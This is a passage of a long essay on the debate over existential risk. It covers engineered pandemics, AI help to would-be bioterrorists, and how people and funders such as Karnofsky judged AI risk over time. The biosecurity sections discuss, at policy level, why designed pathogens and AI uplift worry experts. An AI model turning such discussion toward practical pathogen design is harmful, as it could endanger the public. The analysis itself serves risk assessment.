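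Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought this was much less reassuring about designed diseases. Rabies kills nearly everyone who goes untreated, and the 1918 influenza reached almost every community. No known disease combines the worst features of the others, and evolution would be unlikely to produce one, but a designer might try to. In a companion note, *Human Agency and Global Catastrophic Biorisks* (2017), they argued that most catastrophic biological risk comes from people. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy, made the same point more recently in an interview with 80,000 Hours. "We can do worse than nature," he said, comparing this to making materials stronger than any found in nature.

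The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because an engineer can test a new material until it breaks, but nobody can test a pathogen in a worldwide pandemic before releasing it. A designer would have to guess from laboratory results how the disease would spread among billions of people who were trying to avoid it. Karnofsky complained about the same lack of feedback in work on AI safety, but here it would hinder the attacker. A released pathogen would also keep evolving, and the strains that spread best might be milder, although this might not happen soon enough to help.

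The Soviet bioweapons programme gives some idea of how hard it is to make effective weapons from pathogens. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that the programme employed 9,000 scientists at its height and reportedly stored more than 20 tons of smallpox. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, complains that Ord left out how little it achieved. He quotes a weapons expert who concluded that, in 20 years, the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of even a single battle.

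Thorstad is right that the size of the Soviet programme is a poor measure of its success, and its failure is good evidence that such work is hard. But the failure is weaker evidence about what someone who didn't care who died could do, because generals want weapons that they can aim and that won't kill their own troops. The Soviet scientists also had much older technology than is available today.

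### A wider circle of people

Even if designing such a disease is very hard, it may get easier. Nouri and Chyba compared biotechnology to computing, in which individuals came to own more computing power than the most advanced nations had a few decades earlier. The New York team needed three years to make poliovirus, but a year later another laboratory made a virus of similar length in two weeks. Chyba used this example, quoted in Brookings (2013), to show how quickly the work was speeding up. Rees and Pinker noted that the first draft of the human genome was part of a $3 billion project, while reading a person's genome now costs less than $1,000.

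As more people become able to engineer a catastrophic disease, it becomes more likely that one of them will want to release it. Suppose that each year, one in ten million of the people with this ability would do so. If 1,000 people had the ability, we should expect a release about once in 10,000 years. We should expect one about every year if ten million people had it, even though the proportion willing to release a disease would be the same.

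Governments would also find it hard to monitor so many people. Chyba argued in *Biotechnology and the Challenge to Arms Control* that treaties take too long to negotiate when the science moves this fast, and that inspections may not suit a technology that is small and widely available. Building nuclear weapons requires large and unusual equipment, but a laboratory that makes a dangerous virus may look much like one that makes a vaccine.

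But the calculation above assumes that people who want to kill everyone are as likely as anyone else to have the ability to do it. Working with viruses usually takes years of training, and such people may be less likely to finish it or to work patiently with others. Cheaper genome sequencing also doesn't give anyone laboratory skills. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.

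Millett and Snyder-Beattie's main example of malice was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. They wrote that it had sought biological weapons to cause human extinction. Thorstad says this is false, and that anyone who checks the research can see it. Whatever its aim, the cult had members with advanced training in biology and still failed to turn anthrax into a weapon. That failure offers some reassurance, but only as long as making such weapons stays difficult.

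Nouri and Chyba warned against studying what attackers could do without also studying their motives. They noted that George Kennan's 1947 article on the Soviet Union, which shaped American policy for decades, was nearly all about Soviet motives and hardly mentioned weapons. They also worried that rules meant to prevent bioterrorism could hold back medical research. About 14 million people a year were dying of infectious diseases, mostly in poor countries, so such rules could cause far more deaths than bioterrorism ever had.

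### Rees's bet with Pinker

Rees did more than anyone to bring this argument to the public. In *Our Final Century* (2003) he wrote that our present civilisation had no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. Millett and Snyder-Beattie later reported this as a 50 per cent chance of human extinction, which is a much stronger claim, because a civilisation can fall while many people survive.

Rees also bet on the website Long Bets that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Pinker took the bet in 2017 for $400, with the winnings to go to charity.

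Pinker argued that predictions of doom are easy to make and had all proved false. He thought people admire pessimists as serious and dismiss optimists as naive, which distorts their sense of the odds. He also thought that few people want senseless destruction, and that very few of those have the skill and discipline to make a new disease. Rees replied that a long run of good years can be misleading. Investors can lose in a day what they gained over many years, and a single disaster could likewise outweigh decades of falling violence and disease.

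Then Covid-19 caused far more than a million casualties. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the winner depended on where the virus had come from. In January 2021 most experts thought it had come from animals, but Rees and Pinker agreed that they could not rule out a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan, and they postponed deciding who had won.

They eventually agreed to follow a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the virus's origin. The question had a fixed deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. Pinker (2024), in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, wrote that he had won but that this did not settle the scientific question. The science writer Matt Ridley had expected the wrong man to get the money.

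The bet was a good test of whether a man-made disease would soon cause a disaster, but a much weaker test of the risk of extinction. A million people is about one in 8,000 of the world's population, so a win for Rees would not necessarily have made extinction look likely.

### Putting numbers on extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried to estimate that danger directly in three ways, and they called their results rough first guesses. The simplest way was to use answers from an informal survey of people at a 2008 conference in Oxford. They thought these answers were probably unreliable, so they also made two estimates from other evidence.

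One of these began with laboratory research on dangerous influenza viruses. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy working for the US government, had put the yearly chance that an accident in such research in the United States would start a pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse. They then multiplied it by four, because they assumed that the United States did a quarter of the world's research:

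0.002% to 0.1% × 2 × 4 = 0.016% to 0.8% a year

Finally, they assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would be an existential disaster. They called that figure "somewhat arbitrary" but thought it was very cautious.

The other estimate came from past attacks and wars. Attacks seem to become rarer at a steady rate as they get larger. In the terrorism data, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely, a pattern statisticians call a power law. If this pattern held for the largest attacks, about 14 attacks in a million would kill more than five billion people. If there were one attack a year, and an attack that large had a one in ten chance of leading to extinction, the risk of extinction would be about 1.4 in a million a year. A similar calculation for biological war gave 0.5 in a million.

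They then assumed that spending $250 billion over a century to bring the world's health systems up to a basic standard would reduce the risk of extinction by 1 per cent of its original level. The table gives the cost per year of life saved.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per life-year, counting future generations | Cost per life-year, discounting later years at 5% |
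|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 50 | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Laboratory research | 1.6 to 80 in a million | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Past attacks and wars | 50 to 140 in a million | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

Preventing extinction was at least 100 times as cost-effective as preventing smaller attacks if future generations were counted. But when later years were discounted, it was less cost-effective under the two cautious estimates than ordinary health care in rich countries, where the limit is usually $100,000 for a year of healthy life. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledged this, and calculated that the near-term benefits alone would justify the expense of preventing extinction only if the risk was above one in 10,000 a year.

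For anyone who accepted the cautious estimates, the case depended on the argument about the size of the future. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that, without a biological disaster, ten billion people would be alive at any time for the next 1.6 million years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lists ignoring other dangers among the common errors in such calculations. If all other causes carried a 10 per cent risk of extinction every century, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 more years. Each life-year saved would then cost 1,600 times as much, raising the $18 to $50 in the bottom row to roughly $29,000 to $80,000. That may still be worth paying in a rich country, but malaria nets save life-years for far less.

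The estimates could also be far too low, because they rely on past events and the main worry is that biotechnology will make future attacks unlike past ones. Millett and Snyder-Beattie admitted that their figures might be wrong by many orders of magnitude in either direction. They recommended more research before anyone spent large sums, which seems right given such uncertainty.

### From millions of deaths to everyone

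The hardest step in the argument is from a terrible pandemic to human extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed a probability for this step in both of their cautious estimates, one in 10,000 in one and one in ten in the other. Karnofsky's 2014 diagram of bioterrorism, which gave extinction only a thin slice, was also a guess about this step.

A disease that killed everyone would have to reach remote islands and isolated settlements, kill people with rare genetic resistance, and overcome every attempt to stop it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledged these difficulties but also gave examples of diseases that had destroyed most or all of a population. When European diseases reached North America, the Massachusett lost 86 per cent of their people and the Western Abenaki 98 per cent. Disease has also wiped out several species of amphibian and a species of rat on Christmas Island.

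These examples show that disease can kill almost all of a population, but also that killing the rest is much harder. If 98 per cent of seven billion people died, 140 million would be left. The Western Abenaki faced several new diseases at once, with no immunity and no modern medicine, and the rats lived on one small island. Interviewed by Pierson and Gibert for the podcast episode *David Thorstad*, Thorstad pointed out that humans are numerous and spread out, can make vaccines, and that some even live on nuclear submarines.

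A collapse without recovery would still count as existential, and Ord thinks most of the existential risk from natural pandemics is of this kind. The argument then depends on whether 140 million people could rebuild, which biological evidence can't settle. Parts of Europe lost a quarter to a half of their people in historical plagues without a lasting collapse, which gives some reason for hope.

Thorstad's main target was Ord's estimate that engineered pandemics have a one in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. That is more than 200 times the higher of the two cautious estimates. Thorstad found that Ord's chapter listed laboratory accidents, weapons programmes and new techniques, all of which sceptical experts already knew about. The worst outcome modelled in Gryphon's study of risky research, which was about a thousand pages long, was 80 million deaths. Ord had also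 suggested that states might build a doomsday disease as a deterrent. Thorstad replied that states already have nuclear weapons, which are easier to target than a disease.

He had argued that Covid-19 would never destroy humanity even if it happened 10,000 times, and some of his readers thought he was being unfair. One answered that Covid-19 killed well under 5 per cent of those it infected, and that the right comparison was 10,000 different pandemics, some of them much deadlier. Another pointed out that nobody in 2023 could have direct evidence of what amateur biologists would be able to do in 2085.

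Both replies are good, because the lack of a precedent doesn't make something impossible, especially when the technology is changing. But they don't support a probability of one in 30 any more than one in 30,000. Thorstad also overstated his case when he wrote that most experts are deeply sceptical. The work he cites is mostly about terrorists and amateurs in the near future, and in a later forecasting tournament the biorisk experts gave engineered pathogens a median 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. His stronger objection is that Ord never showed how a pandemic would go from killing a great many people to ending humanity's future.

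### Arguments that people kept private

Ord and others may have had more detailed reasons that they chose not to publish. Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for true information that could cause harm if it spread. An exact explanation of how a disease might kill everyone is an example, because it would help the few people who wanted to do it. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky could argue about AI in public for years because nobody could use their blog posts to build a superintelligence, but a similar debate about pathogens might help somebody make a dangerous one.

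There was some evidence for the fear that even vague warnings could draw attention to biological weapons. In a 1999 memo that journalists later found on an al-Qaeda computer, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

Caution about sharing dangerous details made the public case thin and hard to test. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that when he pressed effective altruists for a detailed argument, they said they couldn't share it because it was an information hazard. He asked one senior person why they didn't tell the CIA, and got no answer. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, an essay by someone who works to prevent such disasters, is explicitly meant to share a worldview rather than persuade sceptics.

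An outsider can't tell whether a secret argument is strong or weak, and its supporters can't be very sure either if the only people who hear it already agree with them. The danger of misuse was still a good reason not to publish everything. It would have been better to let sceptical specialists examine the details in private and then say publicly whether they had changed their minds. Without that, readers had to either trust the people who claimed to know more or rely on the weaker public case.

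### What has happened since 2020

Thorstad credits effective altruists with being one of the few groups that warned about pandemics before Covid-19. But he adds that they had warned of pandemics that could end humanity's future, and Covid-19 came nowhere near that. The pandemic also showed how much people can do to fight a disease once they are frightened. By one estimate, restrictions in Wuhan and the surrounding province had cut the number of cases by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. Scientists developed vaccines within a year. A much deadlier disease might make people even more careful, but it might also lead the workers who supply food and power to stay home.

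In December 2024, 38 scientists described the danger of "mirror" bacteria, to which several of the usual objections do not apply. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so the scientists feared that people, animals and plants might have little defence against it. Such a bacterium might not need to pass from person to person, in which case the trade-off between killing and spreading would offer no protection.

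Nobody could make a mirror bacterium in 2024, and the group thought it would take at least another decade. Its warning carried unusual weight because some members had hoped to create mirror life themselves and were now asking other scientists not to try. The group also published a long technical report that critics could examine. Nobody has tested the report's main predictions, though, and a mirror bacterium might struggle to find food it could use.

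AI has revived the older worry that more people could become able to engineer pathogens. Amodei, who told Tallinn in 2011 that there might be no bomb to defuse, now fears that a large number of people would kill millions if AI made it easy. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the evidence is limited because nobody has yet carried out a real attack of this kind. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts expected the risk of a large man-made epidemic to rise substantially if AI models could pass certain tests. But the institute asked about epidemics that killed more than 100,000 people, a threshold far below extinction.

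A review of the research in December 2024 found no immediate risk from the language models of the time. But by April 2025, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, OpenAI thought its models were close to giving bioterrorists substantial help.

The best direct test so far is a randomised trial published in 2026. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience biology tasks to do over several weeks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others could use only the internet. There was no real difference in how many completed the main sequence of tasks: about 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, so the models may have helped a little.

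The trial is good evidence that AI had not turned beginners into skilled biologists by mid-2025. But so few people in either group finished that it could easily have missed a small benefit. Nobody has published a similar laboratory trial with the stronger models of 2026.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not reached the company's threshold for help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. An attacker with money and trained staff is closer to the old state programmes than to Rees's lone fanatic, so the finding is weaker evidence that the circle of people capable of such an attack is widening rapidly. Outsiders can't fully check Anthropic's judgement of its own model, because publishing the details of such tests could help an attacker.

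## Whether a claim's strangeness should count against it

When most people first hear that advanced AI or an engineered pathogen might end human history, they find the idea absurd. Early effective altruists disagreed about whether that reaction was evidence against it. Yudkowsky gave his answer in a 2007 essay on the absurdity heuristic, the mental shortcut of rejecting a claim because it sounds outlandish.

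Yudkowsky thought the short cut of dismissing strange claims had some use. Almost all dropped objects fall, so anyone who says that an object will float upwards is usually wrong. But a helium balloon rises, and someone who knows the physics should trust the calculation over the appearance. He thought people should also trust good statistics over appearances, and that appearances were a very poor guide to the world fifty years ahead. In 1913 American prosecutors accused the inventor Lee de Forest of fraud for selling shares in a radio telephone company, partly because of his "absurd" claim that people would soon be able to send the human voice across the Atlantic.

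As far as he knew, none of the twentieth century's surprises had broken the law of conservation of energy, so he did not conclude that anything could happen. A claim that breaks a well-tested law of physics is therefore much more doubtful than one that merely sounds like the plot of a film, and the arguments about AI and pathogens don't require breaking any such law.

But Yudkowsky went too far when he claimed that, over the last few centuries, people who judged predictions by their absurdity had done worse than if they had said "I don't know". As one reader pointed out, he was thinking only of absurd-sounding things that had happened. Suppose that one in ten absurd-sounding predictions comes true, and a scoffer gives each of them a 1 per cent chance. If forecasts are scored by averaging the squared errors, a common method in which lower is better, the scoffer scores 0.098, while someone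 who gives every prediction a 50 per cent chance scores 0.25. The best single probability to give them all, 10 per cent, scores 0.09.

Someone who dismisses strange claims will forecast quite well but could still choose badly when donating, because work on a danger with a 10 per cent chance of being real is worth ten times as much as the same work on a danger with a 1 per cent chance.

### Disasters nobody has seen

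Yudkowsky also wrote a chapter on the psychology of risk for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In the 2006 draft, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, he described people on flood plains who refuse flood insurance even at heavily subsidised prices. They seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Dams can increase the average yearly loss because they stop the small floods, so people take fewer precautions and the rare flood that gets through does far more damage. Yudkowsky suspected that people similarly underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody has ever seen it happen.

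Fifty years without a disaster is only weak evidence against a risk of 1 per cent a year, because the chance of getting through 50 years at that risk is still 61 per cent. It is strong evidence against a risk of 10 per cent a year, which people would escape for that long only about once in 200 times. Extinction adds another problem, because people can only look back on a past in which humanity survived. Our long survival is still some comfort about natural dangers, but we can learn very little from it about machines and laboratory methods that didn't exist until recently.

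Other research in the chapter is more awkward for people who worry about AI. It found that adding details to a story often makes it more convincing, even though the details make it less likely to be true. In one experiment, a group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave a higher estimate for the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. A vivid account of how an AI might take over could mislead people in the same way.

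Yudkowsky replied that humanity could go extinct in many different ways, and that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. If seven independent dangers each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 52 per cent. That is a good reason to worry about extinction in general, but the classic argument about AI needs several claims to be true at once. If a disaster requires seven steps and each is 90 per cent likely, the chance of the disaster is only 48 per cent.

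People are also far too sure of themselves. In one study Yudkowsky cites, people who put the odds that they were right at a million to one or higher were right only 90 per cent of the time. This is a reason to doubt anyone who calls an AI disaster either impossible or certain. Yudkowsky admitted that he had once given AI a 90 per cent chance of arriving between 2005 and 2025, and that the claim now seemed to him "like complete gibberish".

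Eliezer Yudkowsky ended his paper on cognitive biases and global risks by warning that finding a bias in an opponent doesn't show that the opponent is wrong, because any true idea that makes people uncomfortable will look like some known mistake. Someone who wants to know how often asteroids hit the Earth has to study asteroids rather than people's biases about them. Similarly, Karnofsky's friends could not show that AI was dangerous by accusing him of using the absurdity heuristic, which means dismissing a claim because it sounds strange.

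### The case for common sense

People have long predicted disaster, and they have usually been wrong. In 1968, for example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and famine on that scale never came. Someone who takes the outside view judges a new claim by how often similar claims have turned out to be true, however convincing its details sound, so they start by giving a new prediction of doom a low probability.

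It isn't obvious which past claims to compare with AI risk, though. The case for AI risk looks weak beside old prophecies of the end of the world, but stronger beside warnings that a new weapon would change who held power. The record of failed predictions is also weaker evidence against claims about extinction than it seems, because nobody would be left to count a correct prediction. This doesn't apply to predictions of smaller disasters, like Ehrlich's, because people would have survived to count those.

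Beckstead made a more careful case for caution in 2013, the year of his thesis on the far future, and credited many of the ideas to Karnofsky. His rule, which he called common sense as a prior, was that people should believe what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if that group had the same evidence and were trying hard to be right. A prior is the estimate someone holds before looking at a particular piece of evidence. He wanted signs of trustworthiness that many others would accept, such as success in business or science. As a rough guide, he suggested the top tenth of people with an Ivy League education or its equivalent.

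His rule allowed someone with unusual evidence to disagree with almost everyone, as long as sensible people would agree with them after seeing it. He suggested testing this by trying to persuade such people, but winning an argument was not enough. The world's cleverest creationist would probably win a debate against an ordinary student, but the student should hardly change their mind about evolution.

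Beckstead thought people often have good beliefs that they can't defend. Villagers in Java used to treat night-blind children by dripping juice from a lamb's liver into their eyes and then feeding them the rest of the liver. They didn't count the eating as part of the treatment, but it gave the children the vitamin A they needed. Likewise, when Karnofsky's friends found the arguments about extinction crazy but hard to refute, they may have been right without knowing why.

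The villagers, however, could see whether the children got better, so they had some chance of abandoning a useless remedy. Common sense comes partly from such experience, and nobody has had any that could show which worries about superintelligent machines are sensible.

Beckstead thought the people drawn to LessWrong and effective altruism, including his own friends, probably shared blind spots, and that sensible outsiders who knew these groups better would still not share their confidence in many unusual views. But he didn't think common sense supported ignoring the far future. Most people agree that better schools or governments today would help later generations deal with their problems. Ignoring the far future requires believing that such effects are close to zero, which is itself a bold claim.

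He admitted that the rule was weak where people would not consider an argument carefully, and AI risk in 2013 was arguably such a case. He also thought it was more reasonable to defy common sense when a bet could bring a huge benefit, would lose little if it failed, and would be settled fairly soon. Work on AI risk could bring a huge benefit, but its supporters might wait decades to learn whether they were right.

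Scott Alexander later attacked the general idea that other people will correct our errors. In Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, he imagines someone who hears about evolution and finds it too absurd to consider further. If that person waits for others to challenge them, they will be corrected only if the others are less lazy. This complaint is fair, and it is serious if experts are also waiting for someone else to correct them.

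### One long argument or many rough ones

Karnofsky described two styles of reasoning that explain much of his disagreement with the Singularity Institute. In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. The EA Forum entry *Sequence vs. cluster thinking* quotes his definition. In cluster thinking, a person looks at the decision from several angles, some very crude, and weighs the conclusions against each other. One angle might be a detailed calculation, and another only a feeling that similar plans have gone badly.

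The two styles can lead to different choices. In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, with one that does research to make settling space more likely. A sequence thinker might estimate what a dollar buys at each charity, multiply the research's effect by the number of people who could live in space, and choose the research. A cluster thinker would include that calculation, but also ask whether such research has worked before and what knowledgeable people think of it.

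A cluster thinker also limits how much any one uncertain argument can count. If a shaky argument implies that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty, a cluster thinker gives it no more weight than if it implied ten times. This reduces the harm from a bad guess that people would otherwise multiply by an enormous number. But if one cause really is 100,000 times as important, a cluster thinker may never act as if it were.

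A cluster thinker's work is also harder to check. A sequence thinker shows each step, so a critic can point to the wrong one, whereas a cluster thinker can always say that the other angles seemed more important. Karnofsky (2014) wrote in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* that people who rely on sequence thinking often ask naive questions about an unfamiliar subject but eventually understand it more deeply, while cluster thinkers often have sensible beliefs from the start but improve less with further study.

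If that is right, cluster thinking was a good way for a newcomer to judge AI risk in 2007, but a worse way for someone who had already spent years on the subject.

### What experts' silence is worth

The angle that mattered most to Karnofsky was the lack of support from experts. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this should have counted. Silence is evidence against a danger only if experts would be more likely to stay silent when the danger isn't real:

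chance the danger is real, given silence = (prior × chance of silence if it is real) ÷ (overall chance of silence)

Suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent chance that a danger is real. If experts have examined it and can speak freely, they might stay silent 10 per cent of the time if it is real and 90 per cent of the time if it isn't. The probability that the danger is real and the experts stay silent is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the probability that it isn't real and they stay silent is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If they do stay silent, the chance that the danger is real falls to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.72), or about 3 per cent. The numbers in the table are invented, and every row starts from 20 per cent.

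| What the experts have done | Chance of silence if the danger is real | Chance of silence if it isn't | Chance the danger is real, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined it, and can speak freely | 10% | 90% | 3% |
| Examined it, but fear looking foolish | 60% | 90% | 14% |
| Hardly looked at it | 95% | 99% | 19% |
| Equally likely to have examined it freely or hardly looked | 52.5% | 94.5% | 12% |

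An outsider who hears nothing from the experts therefore needs to know what they have been doing.

Experts might fail to examine a risk for ordinary reasons. Yudkowsky cites an experiment in which smoke came into a room from under a door. When people were alone, 75 per cent of them left to report it. When they were with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10 per cent did. The actors' calm made it seem that nothing was wrong. AI researchers who saw their colleagues ignoring the subject might have reasoned the same way, and by ignoring it too, they would have reassured others.

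Experts may give an opinion on a claim without having thought about it much. When the physicist Leo Szilard suggested that a nuclear chain reaction could be used to build a bomb, Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!", because he thought the possibility too remote to investigate. But people forget the many times experts dismissed ideas that really were wrong.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

In 2012 Karnofsky held a view close to the one in the first row of the table. He began to doubt it after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked on AI. According to his essay for Open Philanthropy, those people's colleagues were mostly uninterested in the Singularity Institute's worries, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of looking unserious, but didn't necessarily have a reason for dismissing them.

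GiveWell began a short investigation of AI risk in January 2014 and talked to a few AI researchers. By June, Karnofsky's best guess was that action might be useful and that people were neglecting the problem without good grounds for waiting.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then gave him an accidental test. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before it came out and thought it made much the same case as the Institute, only more clearly and carefully. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", that of making a powerful AI pursue aims that fit human values. Karnofsky also heard from friends in the field that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, so those colleagues could hardly have refuted them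 already.

Some prominent researchers dismissed the danger from advanced AI. Andrew Ng compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun played it down at the time. Karnofsky found none of the criticisms he saw compelling. He had once felt unqualified to judge the arguments, but by then he had studied them for several years. Ng's remark implied that it was too early to act, an argument Karnofsky had used himself in 2011.

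In early 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. Karnofsky had paused the investigation to wait for it. The open letter that followed was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's book, and he did not treat it as one. But reports from the conference persuaded him that the experts had no strong hidden counterarguments after all. People who attend such a conference are more likely than most to take the risk seriously, so it was an imperfect place to look for sceptics. Still, if everyone in the field had known of a decisive objection, somebody there would probably have mentioned it.

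Karnofsky concluded that the problem did not fit naturally into any existing field. It mixed technical and social questions, had little to do with anything computer scientists needed to solve soon, and did not belong to any one branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and some of the staff at MIRI, as the Institute was now called.

This was a good reason to stop counting the experts' silence against the claim. In the table, someone who learns that experts have hardly looked goes from 12 per cent back up to 19 per cent, still below the 20 per cent they started with. To go above 20 per cent, they need evidence that the danger is real. Russell's agreement was some evidence of this, because he was an expert who had examined the argument. The views of Bostrom and MIRI's staff were weaker evidence than they might seem. People who find a danger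 unconvincing rarely spend ten years thinking about it, so those who have thought about it most will usually be believers.

### The rules he adopted

In 2016, Karnofsky set out how he planned to recognise the next such cause sooner. He would be slower to treat a lack of expert endorsements as evidence that an argument was wrong, and would give more weight to arguments that serious people in effective altruism were discussing. He would also spend more time investigating ideas that sounded "wacky", and would need less proof before deciding that people had ignored an idea rather than refuted it.

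*Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), a public summary of the essay, described a type of argument that Karnofsky used to distrust. Such arguments were simple and logical and had no clear flaws, but they reached surprising conclusions and made many people uncomfortable. He now thought they generally deserved serious attention until someone found a flaw. In reading about the history of philanthropy, he had also found many people who seemed to have achieved remarkable things mainly by thinking ahead, without the trial and error he had once thought essential. He tried to allow for people remembering successes better than failures, but he could only guess how much to adjust.

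These rules are easier to accept as advice about what to investigate than about what to believe. Studying an idea for a few weeks costs little, so a funder can look at twenty strange ideas to find one good one. Karnofsky kept this distinction, saying he was still unwilling to bet on an idea he hadn't investigated much and still thought effective altruists gave too little weight to feedback.

His trust in the movement is riskier. He had found that several of its favourite causes, including farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness, also did well on his own tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability. That is some evidence of the movement's good judgement, but the movement had helped to develop those tests, so a mistake in them could mislead both the movement and him. He wrote that he wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind, and that he still sympathised with people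 who held his old view.

### The rules that AI risk breaks

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who was worried about AI, tried to explain why so many of his colleagues were not. Nobody has time to examine every alarming claim, so people need quick ways to decide which ones to ignore. *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* gives eight sensible rules that would lead a busy researcher to ignore the claim that AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk"). Some of these rules have held up much better than others.

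| Rule of thumb | How it applies to AI risk in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ignore worries that only outsiders have | No longer applies, because many leading researchers are worried |
| People who raise alarms about new technology are usually wrong | Still a reason for doubt |
| Be suspicious if nobody can explain how the disaster would happen | Researchers have seen some of the predicted behaviour, but any full account of a takeover is still a guess |
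| Ignore fears that come from science fiction | Weak, because a story can be about a real danger |
| Distrust claims that nobody can test | Researchers can test how today's models behave, but not whether later ones will end humanity |
| Distrust extreme predictions | Still a reason for doubt |
| Trust your own experience, in which AI systems are stupid | Much weaker, because the systems are no longer stupid |
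| Wait until the problem is closer | Much weaker, although people still disagree about how close it is |

The rule about outsiders was already out of date when Krueger wrote, as he acknowledged. Russell had been speaking publicly about the danger since 2013. In a comment on *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, one reader recalled helping to draw up a list of concerned researchers in 2016 that included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton and Bengio but not LeCun, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

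Someone who followed the most respected experts would have started taking AI risk seriously in about 2023, eight years after Karnofsky did. Whether that delay was a mistake depends on how much the early work achieved and how many false alarms they avoided by waiting.

A reader of Krueger's list on LessWrong pointed out that in 1959 I. J. Good had apparently raised the possibility of machines exterminating humanity. So a serious mathematician seems to have been worried about this nine years before the science fiction film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

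Several people who worked on AI safety disliked the list. One, who described himself as among the field's more senior researchers, complained that it included deliberately weak arguments and put him off discussing the subject. Another commenter, who already knew the case for AI risk, found all the rules quite compelling except the two about outsiders and science fiction, and said the other six made him distinctly more sceptical.

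A third had stayed out of AI safety for years because of the rule about testing. He thought the rule combined two ideas that people should keep apart. The first is that good work is much easier with quick feedback, and he still thought the lack of it was a serious problem for AI safety. The second is that nobody should believe a claim without testing it, which can't work for a warning that people must act on before they know whether it is true.

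Krueger thought researchers should consider the argument if someone they respected presented it well. He was less sure they should if they had only seen a few headlines about Elon Musk.

### Matthews changes his mind

In a 2015 article, Dylan Matthews complained that AI was taking over effective altruism. In 2026 he wrote that it was now "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong. He blames two rules of thumb in particular. The first was that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. The second was to distrust anything that required much imagination about the future, since he thought of himself as a "grumpy empiricist". He now thinks mainstream institutions are worse at prediction than he had believed, or less interested in it.

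Matthews also trusts the people who were worried about AI in 2015 "much, much more". As evidence, he points out that two forecasters from those circles, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025. Their main error was expecting AI companies to earn much less than they did. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted in 2024 that the world would spend $520 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Matthews expected the real figure to be $650 billion to $700 billion.

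Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has spent heavily on AI safety, so he has some reason to think well of the cause. But these predictions are public, and anyone can check them. A bigger problem is that he chose people who had turned out to be right. He mentions the poor record of the Extropians, the online group where Bostrom and Yudkowsky first met, and the count should include them too.

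He thinks his mistake in 2015 was to dismiss the possibility that AI would soon matter enormously. He doesn't fault himself for failing to adopt a particular view of AI's dangers, since the people who were worried disagreed among themselves. He is still extremely sceptical of predictions that the economy will grow by 30 per cent a year, but he no longer rejects them outright.

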